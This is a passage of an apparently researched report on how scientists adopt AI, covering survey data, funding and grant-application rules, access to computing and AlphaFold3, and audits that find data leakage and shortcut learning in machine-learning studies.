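| Springer Nature, March 2026 | 10,480 researchers in 117 countries or economies | Nearly 50% often use AI to gather information and edit |
| *Nature*, 2026 | 1,907 researchers | 25% use AI daily, 26% weekly, 15% monthly, 34% never |
| Anthropic, February and March 2026 | 1,260 social scientists | Over 80% have tried chatbots in research, 20% have adopted coding agents |
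| Google, 2026 | Over 600 scientists | Nearly half use some form of AI daily |
| Wiley, 2025 | Over 2,400 researchers | 84% use AI, 62% for research and publication tasks |

In the Anthropic survey, four times as many social scientists had tried a chatbot as had adopted a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision, so estimates of AI use depend heavily on what counts as use. The Anthropic and Google figures may also overstate use, because both companies sell AI and people interested in a subject are more likely to answer questions about it.

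In Springer Nature's survey, about 48% of researchers with under three years' experience often used AI to find information and edit, compared with about 34% of those with 20 years or more. Fewer respondents used it to review papers or decide where to submit.

Many researchers feel pressure to use AI. Nearly 60% of respondents to *Nature*'s poll thought they would be left behind without it, although nearly half had a negative view of AI and 63% thought the risks of using it to analyse data and literature outweighed the benefits. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, told *Nature* that people who want to "stay in the fight" have no choice. His project became feasible when he used a language model to extract data from articles, which comes close to a scale requirement. There was no performance requirement, since the model made mistakes and did not improve the quality of the work.

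The poll is good evidence that the worry is common among *Nature*'s readers, but it does not show that non-users are losing jobs or grants. Researchers may also misjudge how much their colleagues use AI. According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026), nearly half of journal authors in an Oxford University Press survey did not fully acknowledge using it.

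### Mathematics

The fastest change has come in mathematics, where researchers work mainly with arguments. A model can read a problem, attempt a proof and revise it without waiting for an experiment. If someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can then check it.

In February 2026 the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) compared AI to a graduate student new to research, good at finding literature and drafting papers. It quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. By September, Baker had used AI to prove and formalise new theorems, as he wrote in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann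 hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had estimated a month earlier that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050.

Shortly before that proof, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked early-career mathematicians how AI was affecting them. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports 268 anonymous responses from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. Nearly 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and over three-quarters said the pace of AI was reducing their motivation. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty finding an academic post.

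In a survey of mathematicians, more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for it themselves. DeepTech attributes this to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. That is plausible, though people also pay for tools they dislike because the tools work. The survey spread informally, and worried mathematicians may have been more likely to answer. Respondents reported what they expect, and it is too early to know who will get the jobs.

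Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks, according to DeepTech, after mathematicians had failed to for 167 years. This is strong evidence of a performance requirement for some open problems. The speed also suggests a career requirement, because the credit for a theorem goes mainly to whoever proves it first. A mathematician who needs a year to find a proof by hand may get no credit if a colleague with a language model finds one in a week. But using AI may not be enough to get ahead, because nobody gains a lead from a tool that everyone has, as with AlphaFold in the protein contest. Having many new theorems also makes each one count for less on a CV.

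### Fields limited by experiments

The advantage is smaller where experiments take most of the time. If AI makes a share a of a project's work f times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/f)

The table assumes that AI makes the tasks it helps with ten times faster. The shares are invented for illustration.

| Project | Share of time AI can help with | Speed-up | Speed-up if those tasks took no time |
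|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| Analysing existing data | 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Laboratory study | 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Clinical trial | 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

A better language model would greatly help the mathematician in this example but would do little for the team running the trial, which still has to recruit patients and wait for the results. The experience of mathematicians in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in biology or medicine.

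Scientists' own reports are consistent with this. Those in the Google survey estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and said they spent most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a need to check what AI produces. Having more ideas helps a researcher little if laboratories can't test them as fast as they accumulate.

Experimental scientists still compete in other ways. If two laboratories finish the same experiment on the same day, the one that writes its paper in a week will publish before the one that takes two months. Time saved on writing can also go into grant applications, although some funders limit the use of AI in them. And the formula assumes that everyone runs the same experiments, but a model that helps a biologist choose more promising ones could save months of laboratory work.

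Automated laboratories could also remove part of the delay. Jedlička describes systems that combine AI with robots to carry out experiments. They would help most with quick, repetitive tests, such as trying thousands of chemical mixtures. They cannot speed up ageing in mice or shorten a five-year follow-up of patients.

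## Do funders and employers demand AI, and who has access to it?

Neither the European Union's strategy for AI in science nor the application rules of the main American funder of medical research require all applicants to use AI. Funders are reserving more money for projects that use it, however, and a few programmes accept only such projects. The broadest rules on AI instead limit how much of a grant application a language model may write. Researchers who have adopted AI tend to have colleagues who already know the methods, while having a supercomputer at their own university seems to matter less.

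### Money reserved for AI

The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) aims to speed up scientists' adoption of AI in all disciplines through grants, training, data and computing. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, put about €0.7 billion into AI in science in its 2025 plans, and the Commission wants to double the yearly amount by 2028. It has also launched a €108 million pilot of RAISE, a "virtual institute" meant to pool researchers, computing power and data across Europe. The strategy does not make AI a condition for Horizon Europe applicants in general. National governments provide roughly 90% of public research funding in the EU, so the Commission's choices directly affect only a small part of the total.

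In the evidence report behind the strategy, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Purificato, Bili and colleagues (2025) conclude that AI can help at every stage of research but that adoption remains uneven. They recommend investing in open data, computing, and people who combine knowledge of a scientific field with AI skills. Their conclusions rest mainly on a broad literature review, which can show what AI has made possible but not how researchers without it fare when competing for grants.

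The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several federal agencies are contributing. By October the programme had selected 297 projects in its first year, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (US Department of Energy, 2026). The American administration calls AI "Super Intelligence".

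Money reserved for AI research can still hurt researchers who don't use AI if it comes from existing grants. Suppose a funder has 600 applicants a year for 100 grants, so one in six succeeds, and it moves 10 of the grants to a new AI programme. If 60 applicants move with them, the success rate for everyone else stays at one in six. If the programme attracts only people who would not otherwise have applied, the original 600 compete for 90 grants and their success rate falls from about 17% to 15%. Their success rate would not fall if the funder paid for the programme with new money.

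AI projects also win a sizeable share of grants that are open to any subject. The European Research Council (ERC) lets applicants choose their own topics. According to the European Commission, ERC grants for AI in science came to around €450 million in 2023, about a fifth of the council's budget of some €2.2 billion. That is a larger share than AI papers have in any broad branch of research, judging by their abstracts. But the ERC figure does not show that using AI improves an applicant's chances, because AI projects may also have accounted for a fifth of the money requested.

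### Conditions for those who opt in

The clearest formal requirement is in the European Commission's *RAISE Doctoral Networks for AI in Science (RAISE pilot)*, a programme for training doctoral students. Developing an AI tool, model or method must be an "integral and indispensable part of the research work". Using an existing AI system as an instrument is not enough, so a project that only ran AlphaFold on a set of proteins would not qualify.

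This condition applies only to applicants who opt in. Everyone submits to the ordinary 2026 call for doctoral networks and can tick a box to be considered for RAISE as well. The same reviewers' criteria and scores apply to all proposals. A team with no interest in AI can leave the box unticked and still compete in the call.

AI teams still get an advantage. The Commission draws up the RAISE list from the highest-ranked proposals on the reserve list, which scored well but missed out on ordinary funding. Experts then check that these proposals fit the AI theme. If two teams received the same score just below the cut-off, only the one developing an AI method would have a second chance at funding.

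Other calls favour teams that have used AI before. For its *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, the European Commission asks that at least half the members of a consortium have a proven record of developing AI for research. The two calls for such networks in 2026 drew 11 proposals. Nine met the quality threshold, but the Commission funded only one per call, with budgets of €15 million and €12.8 million.

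A laboratory without a record in AI can join as part of the other half. It can also apply to the winning network for a grant of up to €60,000. The network may spend at most 15% of its budget outside its core activities. For the network with €12.8 million, that is €1.92 million, enough for 32 grants of the maximum size.

### What employers ask for

There is less evidence on employers. In its strategy, the Commission calls AI literacy an "essential skill" for researchers. It plans to update its framework of researchers' competences and launch a self-assessment tool that includes AI proficiency. Universities could use such a framework when they hire, but it does not oblige them to reject applicants who lack AI skills.

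Job advertisements would be better evidence, but most published counts of AI skills in them cover the whole labour market, where software and finance jobs far outnumber academic posts. Even a count restricted to universities could overstate the requirement, because when a biology department advertises for a machine learning specialist, its other biologists may not need AI. A stronger sign of a general requirement would be AI skills listed as essential for posts in, say, medieval history or field ecology, where the work does not obviously call for them.

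### Limits on AI in grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most publicly supported medical research in the United States, restricts the use of AI in writing grant applications. Under a policy that took effect on 25 September 2025, it does not treat an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI substantially developed the whole or any section of it (NIH, 2025). If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant. The policy allows AI to help with "limited aspects" of an application but does not define "substantially". It does not limit the use of AI in the research itself, so a project built around a neural network is as eligible as before.

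The same policy limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, with exceptions for training and conference grants. NIH explained that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Few researchers normally submit more than six a year, so the limit directly affects few people.

An example shows the reason for capping the number of applications per researcher. Suppose a carefully written application has a 20% chance of success, and one that a language model drafts in an afternoon has a 3% chance. If reviewers judge each application independently, a researcher who submits 40 of the quick ones has a 70% chance of winning at least one grant. A researcher limited to six has a 17% chance, slightly below that of the single careful application. Without a cap, researchers who wrote their own applications could lose out to people who submitted worse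 ones in bulk, and that alone might make using a language model a career requirement.

The rules were still in force in June 2026, according to *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, a notice from the University of California, San Francisco. Before submitting an application, the university also requires the lead researcher to certify that the application consists of their own original ideas and that AI did not substantially develop any section. This formal requirement from an employer restricts the use of AI.

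The cap has not stopped the number of applications from growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 under review for the January 2027 round, before the deadlines for small-business grants. The previous record was 33,640, in the May 2026 round. NIH does not name AI as the cause. A cap of six applications per researcher would do little against a broad increase, because if 10,000 researchers each submitted two applications instead of one, the total would rise by 10,000 and none of them would be near the cap.

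As a result, review panels will discuss 30 to 35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half, and applicants will get shorter written summaries. Applications in the middle third can still win funding, but only on the basis of their written reviews.

### Disclosure rules at journals

Journals mostly regulate AI by requiring authors to disclose its use. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has told authors to state how they used AI tools in preparing a manuscript. It does not accept a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the work. *Science* banned text from such tools at the start of 2023, but that November it lifted the ban and required authors to disclose their use instead.

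These rules do not disadvantage authors who avoid AI, because those authors have nothing to declare. The rules are hard to enforce, and many authors do not fully acknowledge using AI. Honest users may worry that declaring it will make reviewers suspicious, a risk that only they take if others stay silent.

### Who adopts AI?

Researchers need to be able to use AI to compete for money reserved for AI research. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023), in *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, studied what distinguished researchers outside computer science who took up AI between 2012 and 2020. They searched titles and abstracts for 47 AI terms to find each person's first AI paper. They matched 23,918 adopters with researchers who had never published an AI paper, had started publishing in the same year and field, and had a paper in the same field in the year of the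 adopter's first AI paper.

In each pair, one person adopted AI and the other did not. The model estimates the chance that it was A and not B from the differences between them:

P(A is the adopter) = exp(βh_A) / (exp(βh_A) + exp(βh_B))

Here h is a characteristic, such as the number of past collaborators with AI experience, and β measures how strongly it is associated with adoption. For example, β is 0.591 for working at an institution that specialises in AI, meaning one in the top tenth by the share of its papers that involve AI. If A works at such an institution and B does not, but they are otherwise alike, the odds that A is the adopter are exp(0.591), or 1.8 to 1. This is a 64% chance, compared with 50% if both or neither worked at one.

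The table shows averages for the two groups. The last column gives the change in those odds if the person works at such an institution or, for collaborators, has twice as many, with the other characteristics in the model held constant.

| Characteristic before adoption | Adopters | Matched non-adopters | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution specialises in AI | 10% | 5% | +81% |
| Institution has a supercomputer | 74% | 71% | None |
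| Past collaborators with AI experience | 14.6 | 9.3 | +71% |
| Past collaborators who were new to research | 55.0 | 52.0 | +43% |
| Past collaborators with computer science papers | 27.8 | 21.1 | +9% |
| Past collaborators with neither background | 155.6 | 146.8 | −61% |

The changes for collaborators are recalculated from the model's estimates. Bianchini and colleagues write that having 10% more AI-experienced collaborators raises the odds by 130%, but their model uses the logarithm of the number of these collaborators. A 10% increase therefore multiplies the odds by 1.1^0.774, raising them by about 8%.

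Experienced colleagues therefore seem to matter a good deal. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that experienced colleagues pass on a rough idea of what AI can do, which may be enough for a biologist or chemist to try it. Young researchers may bring the skills with them. But 90% of adopters worked at institutions that did not specialise in AI, so researchers did not need to be at a specialist institution to adopt it.

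The study cannot show what would happen if a university hired more AI specialists. A chemist who already plans to use machine learning has good reason to look for collaborators who know it, and the model would count those collaborators as a factor that came before adoption. Researchers who like data-heavy work may also be more likely both to meet computer scientists and to adopt AI.

About half of the adopters did not use AI in a later paper. Those whose first AI paper had more computer scientists among its authors were slightly less likely to use it again, after adjusting for their wider networks. They may have relied on their co-authors' skills and been unable to do the work without them.

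Some of these findings may be out of date because the data end in 2020. At that time, a biologist who wanted to train a neural network usually needed someone who could program it. Language models can now write the code, so expert colleagues may matter less.

In a 2023 *Nature* survey that Bianchini and colleagues cite, 80% of researchers who had tried AI named a lack of skills as an obstacle to using it more, and 35% named a lack of computing resources. Most of those with no experience of AI said instead that they did not find it useful for their research. Many non-users may therefore have decided against AI without facing any barrier.

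### Computing power

Having a supercomputer on campus was associated with AI adoption in chemistry and medicine but not across the sciences as a whole, which is surprising given how much computing modern AI uses. Poor measurement may be part of the reason, because Bianchini and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether each university had high-performance computing, and errors in its answers would hide a real association. Researchers at a university with a supercomputer also may not all get time on it, and those without one can rent computing power elsewhere.

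The more important reason is probably that many projects need little computing. Commercial providers rent out graphics processors, the chips that run most neural networks, by the hour. The table uses an illustrative price of $3 an hour.

| Job | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original U-Net (ten hours on one processor) | 10 | $30 |
| Eight processors for a week | 1,344 | About $4,000 |
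| 1,000 processors for 30 days | 720,000 | About $2.2 million |

Almost any laboratory could pay for the first job, and many grants could cover the second. Only a few institutions could afford the third, which is closer to the cost of building a large general-purpose model. Researchers who use a model someone else trained avoid most of that cost.

Researchers who need large machines have very unequal access to them. According to the Commission's strategy, the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These figures include companies' machines, so they do not show how much academics can use. Researchers in several EU countries told the Commission they had trouble getting enough computing power or using it effectively. Many turn to private providers and risk becoming dependent on one company's products.

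The Commission expects new and upgraded supercomputers to more than triple the AI capacity of Europe's shared network. It also plans to spend up to €600 million on access to even larger facilities. Selected EU-funded projects can use the network without a further review and get priority over other requests, so a team that fails to win a grant may wait longer for computing time. Countries outside these programmes gain nothing directly. They include much of sub-Saharan Africa, where researchers publish few AI papers per person.

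### AlphaFold3 and its open rivals

AlphaFold shows how much access can depend on the way a developer releases a model. According to the Commission, two million researchers use it. Most of them need no special equipment, because DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory offer more than 200 million ready-made AlphaFold2 predictions in a free online database. DeepMind also published AlphaFold2's code, so laboratories and companies could run and adapt the program.

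DeepMind did not release the code for AlphaFold3 when it described the model in *Nature* in May 2024. Researchers could use a free web server for non-commercial work, but at first they could run only about ten predictions a day and could not predict how a protein binds to most potential drugs. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, arguing that others could not properly check or build on the work.

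In November 2024 DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial use. Academics can request the trained weights, which the program needs to make predictions, but DeepMind decides who receives them. Its terms also forbid using the predictions to train a competing model. University biologists can work within these rules, but a small drug company cannot use the model for commercial research, however much computing power it has.

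Other groups soon built open alternatives to AlphaFold3 from its published description. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November 2024 under a licence that allows commercial use. They reported accuracy close to AlphaFold3's, but developers' own tests are weaker evidence than a blind contest such as CASP. The OpenFold consortium released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025.

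In CASP16, teams matched AlphaFold3 on protein complexes by running the older, open AlphaFold2 on a massive scale. A team denied access to AlphaFold3 by its licence could do the same if it could pay for the extra computing.

| Form of access | What the user needs | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold database | A web browser | Contains only predictions that someone has already made |
| AlphaFold3 server | A web browser and an account | Daily limits, no commercial use |
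| AlphaFold3 program | DeepMind's permission and a powerful graphics processor | No commercial use, technical skill |
| Open models such as Boltz-1 | A powerful graphics processor | Technical skill |

An open model is therefore not always the easiest to use. DeepMind tested AlphaFold3 on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the databases the program searches for related sequences take up about 630 gigabytes. A biologist at a poorly equipped university may get more from a restricted server that does all the computing than from a program she is free to copy but cannot run. A company with its own computing staff can run almost any program but needs a licence that permits commercial work.

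The database has the lowest barriers, but a chemist who has just designed a new molecule cannot use it to find out how that molecule binds. Free access also does not ensure equal use, since highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

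## Does research done with machine learning hold up?

Research done with machine learning holds up best when outsiders run the test, as they do in the protein and image contests. When researchers test their own models, they often overestimate how well the models work. Audits in medicine have repeatedly found mistakes that can make even a useless model appear 95% accurate. These mistakes seem to be getting rarer in brain imaging, but not everywhere.

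Reliability matters here because researchers may need AI to impress hiring committees and funders even if science would lose little without it. This can happen when a method brings them papers and citations but its findings fail on new data. AI papers have higher retraction rates in many fields, which may be a sign of this problem. But retractions are rare, so audits of how researchers tested their models are more informative.

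### The same patient on both sides of the test

A model can memorise its training cases, so a fair test needs new ones. Data leakage is any flaw that raises a model's test score by giving the model information it would not have in real use. In medicine, it often happens because data from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets.

Suppose a team wants to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. It has scans of 200 people, half of whom have the disease, and cuts each scan into ten flat slices.

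1. The team shuffles all 2,000 slices and sets 400 aside for the test.
2. On average, eight of each person's slices end up in the training set and two in the test set.
3. During training, the network learns to recognise individual heads and memorises which ones have the label "Alzheimer's".
4. In the test, it recognises a head it has already seen and repeats the label.

If the network recognises a share r of the test slices, and its accuracy on people it has never seen is a, its test accuracy is:

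accuracy = r + (1 − r) × a

The table assumes that it recognises 90% of the slices.

| Accuracy on new patients | Accuracy in the leaky test |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 70% | 97% |
| 85% | 98.5% |

On the leaky test, a useless network scores nearly as well as a good one. Careless teams also benefit, because a team that keeps each person's slices together and truthfully reports 85% looks worse than a team whose network only guesses.

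Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, tested this with three networks and scans from 200 people. Accuracy was 94 to 99% when they split the data by slice and 66 to 69% when they split it by person. They then gave each person a random label, so that there was nothing to learn. Splitting by slice still gave about 95% accuracy, while splitting by person gave about 50%.

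A result inflated by data leakage can still contain a real signal. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* trained a model only to tell people apart by their EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Replacing each predicted name with that person's diagnosis identified depression perfectly. But a model tested properly, on people it had never seen, also identified depression well, with an AUC of 0.96 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

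### How common is leakage?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They distinguish eight types. One is using a variable that reveals the answer, as when a study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Another is testing a forecast on events that happened before those in the training data.

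Princeton University's running list of machine-learning papers affected by errors, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Almost a quarter come from a single review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the true number is far higher than 650. That is plausible, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The list can't be used to estimate the share of all machine-learning papers affected, because it covers only cases where someone looked for errors and found them.

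Newer audits cover narrower subjects but report how many studies they checked. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) examined 95 papers, and *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44. Of two reviews from 2026, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* covers dental X-rays and *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* covers brain imaging more broadly.

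| Subject | Checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia from EEG | 119 tests in 95 papers | 74 leaky, 25 clean, 20 unclear |
| Alzheimer's disease | 44 papers | 6 at high risk of leakage, 11 at moderate risk, 27 at low risk |
| Bone loss on dental X-rays | 16 papers | 4 confirmed that they split the data by patient |
| Brain imaging | 91 papers | 85 at low risk |

The difference between the first and last rows may be partly real and partly a result of how the papers were reviewed. Reviewers of the brain-imaging papers relied on the papers' descriptions of how data were handled, and a paper can describe a correct data split that its code does not carry out.

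In the schizophrenia papers, the median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for tests with leakage and 86% for tests without it. To check whether leakage caused such gaps, Racz and Csukly ran the same methods with and without it on three public datasets. Leakage inflated the accuracy even of a method that used a recent model trained on a very large collection of EEG recordings. On data from 38 people with schizophrenia and 39 without, that method's accuracy fell from 89% to 59% when each person's recordings were kept in either the training set or the test set, but not both.

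Researchers can also inherit leakage from a dataset they download. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found that 29% of the test images in one public collection of brain-tumour scans were near copies of training images. In another collection the figure was 66%. Anyone who used the official training and test split would get an inflated score, however careful they were afterwards.

Counting affected papers can exaggerate the damage, because some leaks hardly change the result. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, analysed 2,047 tabular datasets, first correctly and then with deliberate errors. Rescaling the variables before splitting the data, a textbook example of leakage, changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. Choosing between models by their test scores raised it by an average of 0.040. Reporting the best of ten random repetitions raised it by 0.045, although this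 effect vanished in datasets with 5,000 or more rows. Roth did not test images or text, where the leaks in the medical audits had much larger effects.

### An advantage that disappeared

Leakage can make machine learning look necessary for competitive performance when it isn't. Political scientists had long used logistic regression to study civil wars, and several papers then reported that machine learning predicted them far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil war that shared their complete code and data. Four claimed that complex machine-learning models beat regression, and those four were the only ones with leakage. Three filled in missing values using the training and test data together or reused a dataset prepared that way, and the fourth used variables that stood in for the outcome.

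After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected errors in four papers, machine learning did no better than regression in three of them. In the fourth, its lead over regression in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Yet Roth classes mistakes in filling in missing values among the errors that usually do little harm, so an error's average effect across many datasets does not reliably predict its effect on any one of them.

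All four papers appeared in leading political science journals. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a similar case in cancer research, a 2020 *Nature* paper that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the leakage. In both cases researchers were rewarded with prominent publications for results that depended on an error. The corrected civil-war results give political scientists no scientific reason to switch from regression to machine learning, but someone who looked only at the journals might have concluded that they had to.

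### Recognising the source instead of the disease

A model can also fail even when no patient appears twice. In shortcut learning, it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It will then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports the same weakness in tests of newer models trained on images paired with text.

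The best-known failures date from 2020, when many teams built models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients existed, so researchers typically took those images from one collection and the images without COVID-19 from older collections. A model could then classify an image correctly by identifying its collection instead of signs of the disease.

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square, which hid most of the lungs. A network trained on what remained could still identify which of four collections an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92 for every pair of collections. High scores in the published studies were therefore not evidence that the models had detected signs of disease.

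Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, reviewed 61 COVID-19 imaging studies in detail and traced where the images came from. In 16 of the studies, the comparison group included X-rays of children aged one to five. Since most of the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could score well by telling adults from children. The reviewers judged none of the 61 models fit for clinical use. They had already excluded another 258 papers that did not describe their methods well enough.

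In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) tested their own models on images from hospitals and collections not used in training. They had already cropped the images to the lungs to remove dates and other markings.

| Training images | AUC, same sources | AUC, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 from Germany, pneumonia from the United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
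| Both from the same Spanish region | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The perfect score came from only 30 test images, but the drop to 0.38, which is worse than guessing, is hard to explain unless the model had learned to recognise the source. Taking both groups from one region helped somewhat. The second model scored lower on familiar sources and higher on new ones, and both results suggest that it had fewer shortcuts available.

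Passing a check for leakage does not rule out shortcuts. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* found no duplicate images across the training and test sets of the children's X-ray collection that had misled the COVID-19 studies.

### More output, less understanding?

Leakage and shortcuts are errors that someone can find and correct. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised a broader worry in *Nature* in 2024, that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Requarth (2026) summarises their reasoning in *AI won’t fix a broken system*. Researchers who see AI as an objective partner, free of human bias, may trust it too much. Its confident answers can then convince them that they understand data they never examined closely. If a whole field relies on the same tools, trained on the same data, its questions and methods will also converge,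 and fewer people will be able to notice a shared mistake.

The COVID-19 studies fit the first part of this argument, since teams reported excellent scores apparently without realising what their models had learned. But Maguolo and Nanni published their criticism in April 2020, a few months into the pandemic, so other researchers still understood the methods well enough to find the flaw. Scientists also misread data before machine learning existed. Counts of papers and citations cannot show whether AI users understand less than their colleagues. A better test would be to give two groups the same data, let only one use AI, and ask both to predict what would happen under new conditions.

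Researchers have also long relied on tools they cannot fully explain, and this does little harm if they can check the results independently. A biologist, for example, can compare an AlphaFold prediction with an experiment. Checking one AI model against another is riskier because both may make the same error. In one case, three language models all "corrected" the same unusual spelling in a historical document.

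Evidence on convergence is mixed. Requarth cites a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays, in which each additional human-written essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional AI-written one. Admissions essays are very different from research, though. AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than others, but by one measure AlphaFold halted a long decline in the novelty of the proteins biologists study, and machine learning has made a sealed Roman scroll readable. *When AI Meets Science* also found that, excluding citations to computer science, AI papers in most fields were as likely as others to cite work from outside their field. They were more likely to in a few medical fields, including surgery and epidemiology. Tools seem to widen research when they supply data nobody had before, but those that need plenty of existing data may draw researchers towards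 well-studied subjects.

Requarth puts more of the blame on universities and funders, which reward publications, grants and citations instead of progress. The civil-war papers show that research can be rewarded without making progress, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Do the remedies work?

Many of the proposed remedies are checklists. Kapoor and Narayanan designed a "model info sheet" with 21 questions that make researchers justify how they separated their data and chose their variables. They report that it would have revealed the leakage in all four civil-war papers, but this is weak evidence because they already knew what the errors were. Nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) went further in *reforms*, proposing reporting standards for machine learning across the sciences. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, checklists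 have improved reporting in some fields that adopted them. There is little evidence, however, that they make the findings more reliable.

Awareness of the problem has grown. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) examined 177 papers on language models and software. The share that discussed whether a model had already seen the test material rose from 19% in 2023 to 42% in 2025, but only three of the papers tackled the problem directly. Young and colleagues report that high-risk methods in Alzheimer's research fell from 67% of studies in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, though the 67% represents two studies out of three.

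Testing on data from a new site has better support, at least as a way to detect failure. It revealed the failures of the COVID-19 models and of the schizophrenia models that did not transfer between clinical trials. Researchers seldom do it, and only 7 of the 44 Alzheimer's studies and two of the dental studies included such a test. Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried to repair a model by training it further on 80 images of each disease from new sources. Its accuracy on those sources improved, but they could not tell whether it had learned signs of disease or just new shortcuts.

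The new data must also not overlap with the training data. Roberts and colleagues found a COVID-19 paper that reported an outside test on a collection that contained its training images. Public datasets often contain other public datasets under new names, and 83% of the images in one of the brain-tumour collections have a near copy in another.

Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend contests in which an independent organiser keeps the test answers secret, as in CASP and the image contests. Few research questions suit this format, because the organiser needs known answers that competitors have not seen. The outcomes of past civil wars are already public, so political scientists have to forecast future ones and wait to see whether they were right.
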